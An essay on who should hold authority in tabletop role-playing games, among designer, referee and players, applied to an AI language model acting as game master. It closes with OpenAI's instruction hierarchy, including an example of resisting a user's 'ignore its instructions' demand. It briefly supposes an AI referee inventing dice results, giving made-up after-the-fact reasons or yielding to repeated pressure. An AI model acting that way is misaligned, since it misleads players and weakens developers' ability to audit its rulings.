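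Defenders of written rules can best reply that a rulebook need not list every action if it has a general procedure. In D&D, the GM can call for a roll whenever the outcome is uncertain, which covers leaping a chasm and most other stunts. But someone still has to decide which stunts deserve a roll and how hard they are. Petronius mentions players who might claim to pick a lock by performing the act of picking one. He thinks this is wrong, but he also thinks "we can't write rules for every possible nonsense" and would rather leave such cases to GMs than restrict everyone.

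Software can settle much of Ana's leap. It can store her position, her bonus and the number she needs. If the designer set that number at 15, the software can roll, compare the result, and either move her across or apply the damage from the fall. If there is a chest on the far side, it can roll on the treasure table.

Suppose Ana first ties a rope around her waist and gives Ben the other end. The rope won't carry her any further, so the number should probably stay at 15. But it should matter if she falls, because Ben will either hold her or go over the edge too, depending on his strength. Ana might also argue that the rope makes her confident enough to run faster. If the model agrees and lowers the number to 10, her chance rises from 30 to 55 percent, even though the software still rolls fairly.

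The referee can still limit its own freedom here. It can set the number before the roll, tell everyone what it is, and store the ruling so that Chidi gets the same number when he jumps with a rope ten minutes later. Players keep most of the predictability and equal treatment they wanted from written rules, although the model wrote this one instead of the designer.

Ben's "please end this scene" exposes a more serious gap, because a referee that followed only the designer's rules would continue the scene. A designer can add a rule for this, but only after thinking of such a request.

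Even a clear rule may be an error. Suppose the adventure sets the number for the leap at 25, which Ana cannot reach on a twenty-sided die without a large bonus. The designer may have wanted the players to find another way across, or may have mistyped 15. One of the GMs who answered Speidel said it is sometimes hard to tell whether an extreme difficulty is intentional or a mistake. Keeping the number may block the only way forward, but a referee that changes it is acting on its own opinion of how the game should go.

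## The view that the referee's judgment should prevail

On the third view, the referee decides whether the 25 was a misprint. The model may interpret the designer's rules, bend them or set them aside if it judges that this will improve the game. A century before D&D, Prussian army officers were already arguing about whether to trust a referee this far.

### Dice or an experienced officer

In the war game that Georg Leopold von Reisswitz presented to the Prussian king in 1812, the referee, or umpire, could forbid unrealistic moves. Reisswitz's son added dice in 1824. The umpire compared the strength of the two forces, adjusted for terrain and circumstances, and rolled a die whose faces showed the losses and whether the beaten side withdrew in good order or fled. Vego (2012) writes in *German War Gaming* that the umpires calculated results instead of debating them.

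According to Heinemann's *Kriegsspiel dice* (2024), the younger Reisswitz used dice for two reasons. First, nerves and misjudged distances make similar attacks turn out differently. Second, if results never varied, players would find the best move by arithmetic and have no reason to keep troops in reserve.

By 1873, Klemens Meckel, a lieutenant who had fought in the Franco-Prussian War, thought the rules restricted the umpire too much. According to *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019), he complained that the calculations slowed the game without making it much more realistic, and that they kept umpires from passing on what they knew about war. In one of his examples, three platoons cross open ground to attack two that are well dug in. The attackers lose a third of their men on the way, but the rules still give them a good chance of winning because the numbers are now equal. Meckel thought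 real troops would have lost heart long before then. He kept the dice but had the umpire reconsider the odds after each round of fighting, so that a failing attack would need more and more luck to succeed.

Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a senior staff officer, went further in 1876 and dropped the dice, the tables and the detailed rules. He took his method from staff rides, exercises in which officers commanded imaginary troops over real ground. The umpire decided each battle as he saw fit but had to give his reasons in the discussion afterwards. Verdy's version became known as free Kriegsspiel and the older kind as rigid. The free version spread widely. An American general recommended it to his countrymen because the rigid kind had tested even the Germans' patience, and "we have less patience than the Germans".

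Defenders of dice thought the free game gave up too much. Thilo von Trotha had argued in 1870 that shaken troops sometimes beat fresh ones and that dice allow for this. An umpire who always chooses the most likely outcome would never allow such an upset. Julius Naumann warned in 1877 that players would think an umpire's personal rulings biased, and that dice would reduce this suspicion. Heinemann adds that many umpires had little or no experience of combat. Schuurman notes that even writers sympathetic to the free game accepted that it needed very good umpires, and thought that ordinary regiments might be better off with the rigid game.

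The American manual of 1880, quoted in *Notas do primeiro DM*, offered a compromise. When the rules did not settle whether an attempt would work, the referee was to weigh both sides fairly, express the chances as a ratio, and roll. He was seldom to rule the attempt out altogether. A GM who decides that Ana needs 15 to clear the chasm, and then lets her roll, is doing much the same thing.

### How game masters came to have this power

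Hobbyists who fought battles with miniature soldiers kept the umpire's freedom. In *The Origins of Rule Zero* (2021), the games historian Jon Peterson quotes a 1966 rulebook whose only rule was to "simulate reality", and which told players to discard any tables that got in the way. The first edition of D&D (1974) called its rules guidelines and suggested writing changes into the book in pencil, in case they changed again. Another 1974 game, Kam-Pain, let its referee alter, delete or add rules, a power it called "The GM's Cloak".

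These rules applied to particular games, but in 1978 Ed Simbalist, who had designed Chivalry & Sorcery, proposed a "Gamer's First Law" for all role-playing games, based on his advice to change or ignore any rule that was silly. Players now call the idea rule zero, the convention that the GM may change, ignore or add to the written rules. Peterson's best guess is that the name comes from a list of principles that Carl Henderson posted to an internet discussion group, while one of Peterson's readers credits the third edition of D&D, published in 2000. According to White and colleagues, the "Rule Zero" in that edition only told players to check with the GM which rules were in force.

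Gary Gygax, D&D's co-creator, made a stronger claim for the GM in his 1979 *Dungeon Masters Guide*. He told GMs never to hold to the letter of a rule, or let a player quote it at them, if it went against "the obvious intent of the game". He wanted each game "mastered by you and not by your players", but in the same sentence he asked GMs to conform to the game's major systems and keep play uniform. A GM following this advice could overrule Ana when she quoted a badly worded rule, but had less freedom to invent a different game.

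Later editions of D&D added many rules, and some players came to miss the older style. In 2008, Matt Finch gave them a slogan, "rulings, not rules", in his *Quick Primer for Old School Gaming*. In this style, players describe any action they like without checking whether their character sheet allows it, and the GM uses common sense to decide what happens, rolling a die if luck seems to matter. In one of Finch's examples, a player who suspects a hidden pit pours water on the floor to see where it goes. The GM says the water is collecting around a square outline, so the player finds the trap without rolling a die.

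Publishers also rely on the GM to stop players from exploiting the rules. The 2024 *Dungeon Master's Guide* gives the example of a line of ordinary people who pass a spear from hand to hand, each using a rule that lets a character prepare an action and take it when the moment comes. All the handovers fit into one six-second round, so a player might argue that the spear travels at the speed of light. The guide advises the GM to reject this argument because the rule exists to let heroes act at the right moment, not to describe physics. The rules depend on people reading them in good faith, and the GM should talk outside the game to a player who keeps twisting them.

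According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, many players of the Prussian war game Kriegsspiel began using and abusing the rules to win when they were meant to be studying war. A GM may need little power to stop such players. The spear trick, for example, depends on game rules for the handovers and real physics for the damage, so a GM who gives the spear its ordinary listed damage has not changed any rule.

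Some designers tried to do without a referee. In En Garde (1975), dice and rules determined everything, and in Buffalo Castle (1976), a solo player chose among options printed in a book. *4. Role of the Referee*, a set of notes on Peterson's book *The Elusive Shift*, concludes that such formats limited players to basic actions. If a player tries something the rules don't cover, such as pouring water on the floor, someone has to decide what happens.

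However, the move from war to fantasy removed much of the reason for trusting the umpire. A contributor to *D&D's Evolution*, a forum discussion, notes that players of free Kriegsspiel respected the umpire's rulings because he had experience of war. No GM has comparable experience of fighting dragons. If an umpire's ruling on an infantry attack was wrong about infantry, other officers could tell him so. Simbalist, by contrast, describes rolling for an encounter with skeletons and then reducing their number because of the party's condition. He did this to make a better game, not to correct a mistake about skeletons.

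### Hart's scorer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart dealt with a similar difficulty in chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Because nobody can appeal against a supreme court's decision, some sceptics conclude that the law is simply whatever the court says it is. Hart answered with an analogy to games.

Suppose players first keep score themselves, using a scoring rule that everyone knows. To stop disputes from dragging on, they then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A player may now be right that the ball missed the line and still lose the point. The scorer's final ruling can be mistaken because the scoring rule still exists and his job is to apply it as well as he can.

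Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses. People might enjoy it, especially if the scorer were fairly consistent, but it would be a different game. The scorer could never be wrong about the score, and a player who claimed a point could only be predicting the scorer's ruling.

Hart did not think that rules settle every case. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but whether it covers roller skates is less clear, so an official has to choose. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that he gave courts a "rule-producing function" at the margins of the rules but denied that this made judging a game of scorer's discretion. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* reports that in a 1956 essay, which scholars long thought lost, Hart described discretion as reasoned and constrained, a middle ground between arbitrary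 choice and applying a rule that dictates the answer. A few bad rulings don't turn a game with a scoring rule into a game of scorer's discretion. But if the scorer makes them constantly, or openly rejects the scoring rule, the players must either stop accepting his rulings or admit that they are playing a different game.

Rule zero combines the power to interpret a rule, which includes filling its gaps, with the power to replace it, and this argument separates the two. In *Respect Mah Authoritah*, a forum discussion about the fifth edition of D&D, one contributor argues that a GM's authority is mostly for filling gaps in the rules. His example is a player who knows the fireball spell and has the magic left to cast it. The GM might fairly stop her if the group already knew that magic fails in that room. But if the GM invents the anti-magic zone as she casts the spell, he has taken away something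 the rules gave her. Another contributor replies that a GM who can alter rules at all cannot be subject to them.

That reply is correct about D&D, where the GM may have both powers, but the two need different limits. A legislature can change the law without making judges' decisions arbitrary, because it normally announces the change and applies it to later cases. Similarly, if a GM says before the session that magic no longer works underground, the players can plan around the change. If the GM says so only after a player declares a fireball, the players could not have planned for it, and the rule about spells no longer limits the GM.

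### The five commands again

When Ana says "I try to leap the chasm", the referee has to interpret the rules by deciding whether the rope matters and, if the designer gave no number, how hard the jump is. It can also treat the 25 as a misprint if there is evidence, such as every other chasm in the adventure needing 15. But it replaces the rule if it lowers the number only because the story would be better with Ana on the far side, or if it lets her fall without a roll.

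The referee has less discretion over the king's sword, since treasure comes only from the table. If Ana rolls "a fine old weapon", the referee could generously interpret it as the king's sword, provided that the designer has not put that sword somewhere else or given it special powers. But if she rolls twelve copper coins, the referee could not interpret them as a sword.

If Chidi says "Ben hands me his ring", he clearly breaks the rule against speaking for another player's character. If he instead says that he tries to slip the ring off while Ben sleeps, he is speaking only for his own character. The designer may or may not have wanted the rule to cover theft between players, so the referee has to decide, and it should decide the same way if Ben later tries to rob Chidi.

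Dara wants her companion back. The rule that the dead stay dead clearly forbids reviving him, but it doesn't cover ghosts. A referee could let him appear as a ghost who can speak but cannot fight or return to life. This would give Dara some of what she wants while death kept the same consequences it had when Ben turned down his fight. Rule zero, in its broad form, would also let the referee revive the companion outright. The referee would then be treating Ben, Chidi and Ana the same way as if it had obeyed Dara, except that the decision would be its own.

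Once the referee knows that "please end this scene" comes from Ben and not from his character, it should not decide whether the scene is good enough to continue. A referee with unlimited authority over the game might think that decision was still its to make.

### Broken rules and favoured players

If a GM has to fix a rule, that is a reason to think the rule was bad. People often defend a bad rule by saying that the GM can always fix it, which players call the Oberoni fallacy, after the forum user who described it in 2002. If the designer misprints the chasm's number and a good GM notices, the group has a good evening, but the mistake is still in the adventure, and the next group's GM may miss it.

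In *Part One* of a series on D&D, The Ludite objects to rule zero on broader grounds. If rules shape play as much as Edwards thought, a GM who discards them may also discard the experience the designer planned. This is a stronger objection to replacing rules than to interpreting them. In *The Origins of 'Rule Zero'*, a forum discussion of Peterson's essay, a defender of D&D's fifth edition argues that its designers left the rules incomplete on purpose so that each group could adapt the game. On this view, a GM who fills a gap is doing what the designers intended. Another contributor replies that some vague rules amount to "I'm done here, figure it out", and that a gap helps only if the designer also explains how to fill it.

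Discretion also lets a GM favour some players, and military umpires have shown similar favouritism. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy rehearsed its plan in a war game. The officers in charge sometimes set aside results the rules had produced, always in Japan's favour, and came away too confident. At a D&D table, the favoured player is more likely to be the GM's friend, or someone who argues well. Tremblay's article on power in D&D groups examines how a dominant player comes to be treated as an expert through the others' implicit consent. If the GM relies on such a player whenever a rule is unclear, fewer of those rulings will favour the quieter players.

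Secrecy makes favouritism hard to catch. Peterson says that if players can't see how the referee reaches a result, the referee can ignore the rules without their noticing. Simbalist thought it was part of the GM's job to convince players that the GM was following a fixed system even when there wasn't one. One of Peterson's readers doubts that GMs can keep up this pretence, because he has seen them hesitate at the wrong moment or forget to look at the right chart. A language model gives no such signs, and it can write "you needed 15 and rolled 14" as easily with invented numbers as with real ones.

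Defenders of rule zero answer that GMs who abuse their power lose their players. In the discussion of the fireball, the contributor who wanted GMs to plug holes says that a GM who makes up the rules will end up with "absolute authority over bupkis". The threat is real but slow to take effect. Ben may put up with unfair treatment for months because his friends are in the game.

### When the game master is a model

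A human GM hasn't been in a dungeon either, so a model's lack of experience is a weaker objection to its judgment than it seems. But a human GM who has played with Ben for five years may know that he likes his characters to die for a good reason, and can see from his face when he is tired of a joke. The model has only what the players type and whatever it has kept from earlier sessions.

Players can also argue with a human GM, but a good GM yields to good arguments rather than insistence. A model might give Ana her lower number just because she asked four times. Discretion makes this worse, because a model that is allowed to change any rule has no fixed point at which to stop conceding.

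A human GM who treated Ben badly on Monday also has to face him the following week, whereas the model loses nothing if Ben leaves. The company behind the model may lose a customer, but that mainly gives it a reason to make the model more agreeable.

The number of games a GM runs also matters. A human GM who is too fond of heroic sword fights inflicts them on four or five people. If a popular model has the same bias, it will affect thousands of groups, and a group that leaves for another game may find the same model running it. Spendlove and Kline found this kind of bias in their dungeon game, which favoured player success in run after run. Players could also share what they learn, so that once one of them discovers that mentioning a rope lowers the difficulty of a jump, players in other games will mention ropes too.

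On the other hand, a model is in some ways easier to hold to account than a person. Verdy's umpires had to explain their decisions after the game, and a model can do so after every ruling without getting tired or offended. It could state which rule it applied, what number it set and what would have changed the result. This explanation may not describe what produced the ruling, because a model can make up a plausible reason afterward. But developers can run the same situation again with Chidi in Ana's place, or with a politer request, and see whether the ruling changes. They can't test a human GM this way, because a human GM remembers the first ruling and knows that somebody is checking.

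A developer who finds a bias can also correct it for everyone at once by changing the developer message or retraining the model. Paizo has to persuade its volunteer GMs one at a time, and some will carry on as before.

Correction on this scale works best for plain errors, such as a model that rolls two dice when the rules call for one. It is riskier for matters of taste. Suppose many players complain that dungeons are too deadly, and the developer makes the model more lenient. Ana's group, who chose a game in which death was permanent and common, would find their game easier without having asked for it. A human GM's judgment would have changed only in response to them. By default, a model should therefore have the power to interpret rules but not to replace them, and it should record its interpretations so that an update doesn't reverse them unnoticed mid-campaign. If Ana, Ben, Chidi and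 Dara want a referee that will also change the rules to improve the story, they can give it that power themselves.

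## The view that the table's agreement should prevail

If Ana, Ben, Chidi and Dara can give the referee the power to change rules, they can also withhold it. On the fourth view, all authority in the game, including that of the written rules, comes from agreements like this. When the model refuses to let Ana find the king's sword without rolling, it acts for all four players, including Ana, because they all agreed to roll for treasure.

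### The lumpley principle

Vincent Baker (2012), in *Positioning*, recalls working out the theory behind this view with fellow designer Emily Care Boss in the late 1990s. Players call it the lumpley principle, after Baker's website. Under the older of the two versions he gives, if somebody declares something about the imagined world, "it becomes true when everyone assents to it, and under no other conditions". The better-known version defines a game's system, which includes the written rules and much else, as "the means by which the group agrees to imagined events during play".

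Baker was arguing against a common belief that "the rules are the physics of the game world". A damage roll changes nothing in an imagined dungeon until the players imagine the wound, whereas gravity works even on people who have never heard of it. His diagram of play shows the imagined world as a cloud, real things such as rulebooks and character sheets as a die, and the players as smiling faces. In the diagram, the real things and the imagined world can affect each other only through the players.

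A GM's ruling, a sentence in a rulebook and a player's claim are therefore all proposals. Suppose the AI GM announces that Ana's rope has snapped, the rules take away ten points of health for the fall, and Ana replies that she landed beside the king's sword. None of this is true in the game until the group accepts it. The group will probably accept the snapped rope and the damage without comment, because the players accepted the GM and the rules beforehand, but they haven't agreed to let Ana decide where valuable items are.

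*RPGing and imagination*, a forum discussion on EN World, quotes Baker's example of someone saying that an orc jumps out of the underbrush. Sometimes the group agrees with almost no discussion because the right participant said it. Rules can make agreement easier in this way, but a contributor to the same discussion denies that they replace it. The rules have failed if the players don't end up imagining the same thing.

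Players can accept a procedure once and then live with results they dislike. Ana agreed that dice would decide difficult leaps, so she has assented to her fall even though she wanted to land. Most groups would therefore find it absurd to haggle over everything. The designer Ben Lehman, commenting on Baker's essay, parodies such haggling with a GM whose dragon does nine points of damage. The player offers to take five, and they settle on six. Players can also agree to have information kept from them. Baker compares role-playing to poker, in which people commit themselves before they know what is true.

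Lehman asks three questions about any group's agreement:

- How much does each act of consent cover: the whole game, or a single event?
- Can players negotiate, or only accept and refuse?
- Does the group assume consent until somebody withdraws it, or does it wait until everybody has given it?

In one kind of game he describes, the only rule is that the GM says what happens, so a player who disagrees can only leave. At the other extreme, when his own group invents a premise for a new game, they drop a whole idea if one person doubts any part of it. Without answers to these questions, the lumpley principle hardly restricts a referee, since anyone who hasn't left has in some sense assented to everything.

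A language model makes this weakness worse. If the model writes that Ana has the sword, the software may store it and the model may mention it in every later scene, even if Ben disagrees. Baker's principle describes how people come to share an imagined world, but does not by itself oblige a referee to seek their agreement. The fourth view adds that obligation because the players supply the imagination and the time and enjoy or endure the result, while the model has nothing of its own at stake.

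### Rules about the game and rules inside it

In *The Invisible Rules of Role-Playing*, Montola (2008) separates three kinds of rules. Exogenous rules come from the social occasion, such as a ban on discussing other business during play. Endogenous rules belong to the game system, such as the amount of damage a sword does. Diegetic rules exist inside the fiction, such as a city's fine for carrying a sword.

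A referee has to treat these kinds of rules differently. Ana may carry her sword into the city and risk the fine, because breaking a diegetic rule is an ordinary move in the game, but she may not decide that the sword does double damage. The ban on spiders is exogenous because it protects a person, not a character, so the model should not weigh it against the designer's list of monsters as if both were parts of the game system.

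Montola ranks exogenous power above the other two kinds because a game exists only while people are willing to play it. The rules of casino poker can deal with a player who walks out mid-game, but not with one who marks the cards. The people in the room have to settle the cheating among themselves. He adds that role-players often implicitly let the GM settle such crises, so even the GM's final decision depends on the players' consent.

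According to Montola, groups can divide power over the imagined world in countless ways, from an omnipotent GM to a collective with no final authority. Bisogno's *No Gods, No Masters* (2022) surveys designs that have no GM. White and colleagues cite "Power and Control in Role-Playing Games", a chapter by Hammer, Beltrán, Walton and Turkington in a 2018 Routledge handbook, for its attention to how power and authority are distributed at the table. If some groups play happily without a GM, a group that has one has chosen to, and an AI referee also holds the role by the group's choice.

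A referee can hold this view and still be strict. Montola thinks limits on what each person may define give players' choices their meaning and separate role-playing from free make-believe. A referee that enforces the table's agreement will refuse Ana her sword as firmly as one that follows the rulebook, unless the other players agree to let her have it.

### How assent can be hollow

At many tables, nobody can be sure that everyone has really agreed. Tremblay (2025), in *Assigning Expert Authority to the Dominant Player in Role-Playing Games*, explains how one player can come to decide for the rest. She applies sociological work on authority to one invented scene, which can show how the process might work but not how often it happens.

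Billy is the GM for Phil, Tom and Kim, whose characters are about to enter a fight. Tom wants his cleric to search the area. Phil tells him to attack instead, because the cleric has the stronger spells, and lays out what all three could do in the next round. Tom hesitates, since he would rather act in character even at some risk to the group. Kim says nothing, then nods at Phil's plan, and Tom gives in.

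Tremblay divides the process into four steps. In distribution, the others grant Phil authority because he seems to know the most, whether or not he does. In reinforcement, his way of talking strengthens that impression. She argues that habits of speech people associate with men, such as interrupting and listing facts, contribute to this. In affirmation, Phil uses his authority by directing Tom's turn. In validation, Tom's compliance and Kim's nod confirm that authority, which makes the next interruption easier. Kim may like the plan or may just want the argument to end, but the nod has the same effect either way because "only the perception of consent matters". Billy later rejects Phil's reading of a rule, but Phil continues to direct the other players.

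A language model shows many of the signs of expertise that Tremblay lists. It recites rules, answers at once and rarely sounds unsure. If it rules that Ben can't open a door and attack in the same turn, he may stay silent only because he assumes it must be right. Players' silence is therefore weak evidence that they accept its rulings.

Femia (2025), in *Uninformed Consent in TTRPGs*, looked for such problems in players' own accounts. He collected 303 Reddit stories about "nightmare" GMs, meaning those who made play stressful or painful in ways the players had neither wanted nor agreed to. He left out very short posts and posts in which the player seemed at fault, then sorted the rest by theme.

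| What the story describes | Stories out of 303 |
|---|---|
| A controlling GM | 132 |
| Poorly communicated expectations | 76 |
| A player worried about ruining the game by raising a problem | 24 |
| A GM who complained that the players were ruining the game | 19 |

In 58 of the 132 stories about controlling GMs, Femia found no sign that the GM meant to upset anyone. One player disliked a game but heard no complaints from the others, and wrote, "I just shut my mouth and went along with it". Only three stories discussed using safety tools, which are methods of protecting players from distress.

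These figures show that players can stay in a game for weeks without consenting to what happens in it. They can't show how common bad GMs are, because people post on such forums when something has gone wrong, and each story gives one side. Some players said they had been desperate to play, since GMs are scarce. An AI referee is available at any hour, so scarcity is no longer a reason to put up with a bad GM, but Ben would still have to leave his three friends to quit the game.

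### Talking before play

Many groups try to prevent this with a session zero, a conversation usually held before the first session, though a group can hold one later. A5E Tools, a site for one published game, suggests using session zero to discuss boundaries, preferred styles of play and table rules while the players create their characters.

The group may also list content to keep out. PartyForge's *safety tools* explains lines and veils, a widely used method named by Ron Edwards. A line is a hard limit, like the ban on spiders, while a veil allows something to happen out of sight. If torture is behind a veil, the scene fades out and resumes afterwards. PartyForge recommends a shared document in which players can add items anonymously, and says anyone may add a line during the campaign. The safety page for the horror game Liminal Horror lists possible topics, including insects. It also recommends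 an open door, which lets players leave or take a break without explaining themselves.

A group can agree on a list and still disagree about what it covers. Femia imagines a player who asks for no gore and a GM who loves horror films. The GM describes an arrow piercing the character's arm and blood trickling down the sleeve. The player feels sick and betrayed, but the GM doesn't consider this gore and thinks the player is annoyed about the damage. Femia recommends discussing examples in advance. Ana's group could discuss whether "no spiders" covers scorpions, cobwebs or a thief nicknamed the Spider.

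He also suggests putting hypothetical cases to a prospective GM. One is whether the GM would let an enemy in D&D cast Counterspell to cancel Revivify, the spell a player is using to bring a dead friend back to life. Many players consider this unfair, although the rules allow it. If Ana's group had discussed a similar case before the first session, Dara might have found out how the others felt about permanent death before she had a companion to lose.

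### The X-card

No list can anticipate everything in an improvised story. In *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games*, Stavropoulos offers the X-card, an optional tool that lets anyone "edit out any content" that makes someone uncomfortable during play. At a physical table, a player taps or holds up a card marked with an X. Experienced users in *Discussion of X-card issues* point out that the player may say what to remove, which often helps, but nobody may ask why.

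Ben's "please end this scene" is a request of this kind, and it should override the designer's rules, the referee's judgment and the wishes of the other three. The written rules bind him only because he agreed to play by them, and he never agreed to be distressed for the sake of a game. The referee can't overrule him by judging the scene harmless, because only Ben knows how it affects him. To win a vote, he would have to persuade two other people, probably by explaining something he would rather keep private. Femia's 24 worried players suggest that some people in his position would keep quiet instead.

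The power is also narrow. Ana's claim to the sword gives her something and puts the others at a disadvantage, whereas Ben's request mainly removes something from the game. He could misuse it, for instance by stopping a fight just as his character is about to die. The model should stop describing the fight anyway. It can then ask whether he would accept a one-sentence result with no description. If the death itself upsets him, the character should live. An occasional undeserved escape harms the group less than a referee that questions people about their distress.

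The X-card doesn't suit everyone. In a 2017 piece about role-players with post-traumatic stress, P. H. Lee objected that the card's "no questions asked" rule could repeat the silencing that abusers impose. Lee described an alternative in which players talk openly about traumatic material when it comes up. A model should let Ben explain if he wants to, but it should stop whether or not he does.

The card has another advantage for an AI referee, which can mistake "please end this scene" for a line of dialogue but does not have to interpret a button. Shard Tabletop, an online platform for role-playing games, has built an X-card into its chat system. In Ana's game, software could halt the narration as soon as anyone pressed the button. The model would still have to work out what to remove. If Ben didn't say, it could skip the whole scene and avoid bringing its contents back later.

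### Spiders, the dead and the case for unanimity

Any one player should be able to add spiders to the list of excluded content, but removing them should require all four to agree. Suppose Dara added the ban anonymously because she has a phobia. If a majority could lift it, the other three could overrule the one person it protects, and she could defend it only by revealing that she had added it. If Chidi later writes that a spider drops onto Ana's shoulder, the model should leave the spider out without waiting for a complaint, because players who object may be waiting for someone else to speak first.

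Reviving the dead companion is harder, because Dara's announcement is only a proposal and Ben, who relied on the old rule, has a reason to reject it. If all four agree to bring the companion back, the referee should do so, even though the designer's rule forbids it. The fourth view is more flexible here than the view that written rules should prevail. If Ben refuses, the companion stays dead, although Ben might accept a rule that applies only to future deaths.

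Requiring unanimity for every change would give too much power to whoever likes the rules as they are. If the designer misprinted the number for the chasm as 25, Chidi alone could block the correction because he enjoyed watching the others fail. Majority voting avoids this but lets three friends outvote the fourth every time.

A group can combine the two. A majority could settle matters that affect everyone about equally and are easy to reverse, such as whether to make fights shorter. A change that undoes something players have relied on, like the permanence of death, would need everyone's agreement. Ben alone would decide about his ring. The group could also adopt a different arrangement at session zero. If all four agreed then to be bound by majority votes, a later vote that Ben lost would still rest on his consent. Such a vote should not be able to remove his right to stop a scene, though,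 since he can't know in advance what will distress him.

### People who are not at the table

A commenter on Baker's essay imagines that Jane steps away from the table while another player declares that his dagger is drawn. The dagger is now out for everybody except Jane. This is trivial if she is gone for a minute, but it matters more if Chidi misses an entire session and the other three vote to revive Dara's companion.

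The group could not play without Chidi if every event needed his assent. By joining a weekly game, he has accepted that the story may continue when he is away, but not that the others may change its rules or give away his possessions, so those decisions should wait for him. A model can shorten the wait by sending him the proposal and an accurate account of what happened.

The designer is absent from every session, and D&D's publisher has encouraged players not to worry about this. Vector's *Just Make Believe* (2023) quotes the line "Above all else, D&D is yours" from the fifth edition's *Player's Handbook*. It also quotes Kyle Brink of Wizards of the Coast, who told players that they didn't need to have the company at their table. Vector is sceptical of such statements because they often play down the publisher's influence on the community.

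A designer who isn't playing loses little if four people revive a companion in a private game. The players accepted the designer's rules when they chose this dungeon, so those rules should stay in force until the group changes them. The designer has a stronger claim in organised play, where strangers rely on the same rules. A designer who also hosts the game might make fixed rules a condition of using it, which raises the separate question of how a model should rank the host's messages against the players'.

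### Reluctant consent in a text window

Suppose Dara asks whether she can have her companion back. Ana types "yes!!", Chidi types "sure", and after two minutes Ben types "fine". At a physical table, a GM might hear him sigh. The model has only the word and the delay, and Ben may just have been away from his keyboard. It could compare the reply with how he usually writes, or notice that he objected twice before giving in, but it would still be guessing. If it said that Ben seemed unhappy, it might embarrass him into insisting that he wasn't.

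Silence also doesn't show clearly what players have accepted. *Consensus and Power in Tabletop Role-playing Games*, a 2025 article, points out that players use the same ordinary words to change the state of a game and to describe it, so they can't always tell which they are doing. If Chidi says he limps away from a fight and nobody objects, the others may have taken the limp as mere description, and would then be surprised if the model recorded an injury that halved his speed.

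The model can make refusal easy instead of trying to detect reluctance. When Dara proposes the change, it can ask the other three privately, before any of them answers in front of the group. It can tell them the rule will stay as it is unless everyone wants the change, then announce only whether the proposal passed. If it fails, Dara knows somebody objected but not who. Ben may still say yes to please her, but he no longer has to refuse her in public. A player like Phil also has less power over the others because he can't watch them answer.

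Asking players for their agreement interrupts play. González Cohens (2024), in *Taking power (un)seriously*, interviewed four young adults in Chile about their experiences of play. They valued clear communication and boundaries, but their ideal was a feeling of "uncoordinated and unmediated cooperation". Four interviews can't establish what most players want, but a model that held a private vote before opening each door would plainly ruin the game. It can assume consent to ordinary events until somebody objects, and ask only about changes to the rules and anything that would be hard to undo. If Ben never answers, the existing rule stands and dead characters stay dead.

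## Whose words count when several people share one AI

An AI referee won't ask all four players before it revives Dara's companion unless its instructions give their agreement that much weight. AI companies publish guidance on how their models should rank instructions from the company, developers and users. Ana, Ben, Chidi and Dara are all users.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. If Ana's dungeon ran on an OpenAI model, the levels would apply as follows.

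| Level | Source | Example in the dungeon |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec itself | Limits on content that no game can lift |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages it adds | Stricter limits for younger players |
| Developer | The maker of the application | The treasure table, permanent death, the rule against speaking for others |
| User | Anyone who types to the model | The ban on spiders, and whatever the four players ask for |
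| Guideline | The Spec's weakest defaults | No swearing |
| No authority | The model's own messages, results from software, quoted text, images | An earlier ruling, or a rulebook page that Dara pastes in quotation marks |

Users can lift a guideline without mentioning it. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has also allowed swearing. The model can use information from text with no authority, but it should ignore any instructions in that text unless a higher-level instruction tells it to follow them.

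The model collects every instruction that might apply. It then drops any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level contradicts or makes irrelevant, and any that look like mistakes. It follows the rest. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to tutor a student in algebra by giving hints, never the solution. When the student orders it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints. If Ana demands the king's sword, the model should likewise keep rolling on the treasure table.

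OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company ranks instructions. If OpenAI trained its models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. The company also describes the Spec as a target that its models do not fully meet. In OpenAI's tests against the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance.

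OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", but he describes two additions that matter to a referee. The model should not get around a prohibition indirectly, which would rule out having a friendly ghost hand Ana the sword she didn't get from the treasure table. It also should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as the user's actual decision, so it should not take a guess that Ben would give up his ring as his consent.

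The new version also has a section on context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, a preference that the model infers from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. A one-off request does not become a standing preference, so if Ana asks for one easier leap, the model should not make all her later leaps easier. The model should also consider who will read its answer. In OpenAI's example, a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. If Dara tells the model privately about her phobia, it should keep that out of the story everyone reads. Neither KIberblick nor Newsroom America's summary of the changes mentions a rule for several users in one conversation.

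Anthropic's January 2026 announcement of a new constitution for Claude lists Anthropic, operators and users as those the model serves. Operators are roughly what OpenAI calls developers, and the four players would again all be users.

### What the ranking does to the dungeon

The designer's three rules are in the developer message, so they take priority over what any player says. Chidi can't give himself Ben's ring, and Dara can't revive her companion just by saying it happens.

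The ranking may protect those rules too strictly. If all four players want the companion back, their agreement should prevail, but a model that followed the ranking would keep him dead, because a developer message outranks user messages no matter how many users agree. The designer can avoid this by adding that the players may change any of the three rules if they all agree. The model would then be obeying the developer when it revived him.

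Rules that the players agree on in chat are much less secure. The ban on spiders is a user-level instruction, and a later message at that level displaces an earlier one it contradicts. If Chidi writes a week later that a giant spider drops onto Ana's shoulder, a literal reading of that principle lets his sentence cancel the ban, even if nobody else agrees and he has forgotten the ban exists. In a long campaign, the ban may also be lost. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT shortens conversations that are too long for the model to process, and that users may not know which parts it can still access.

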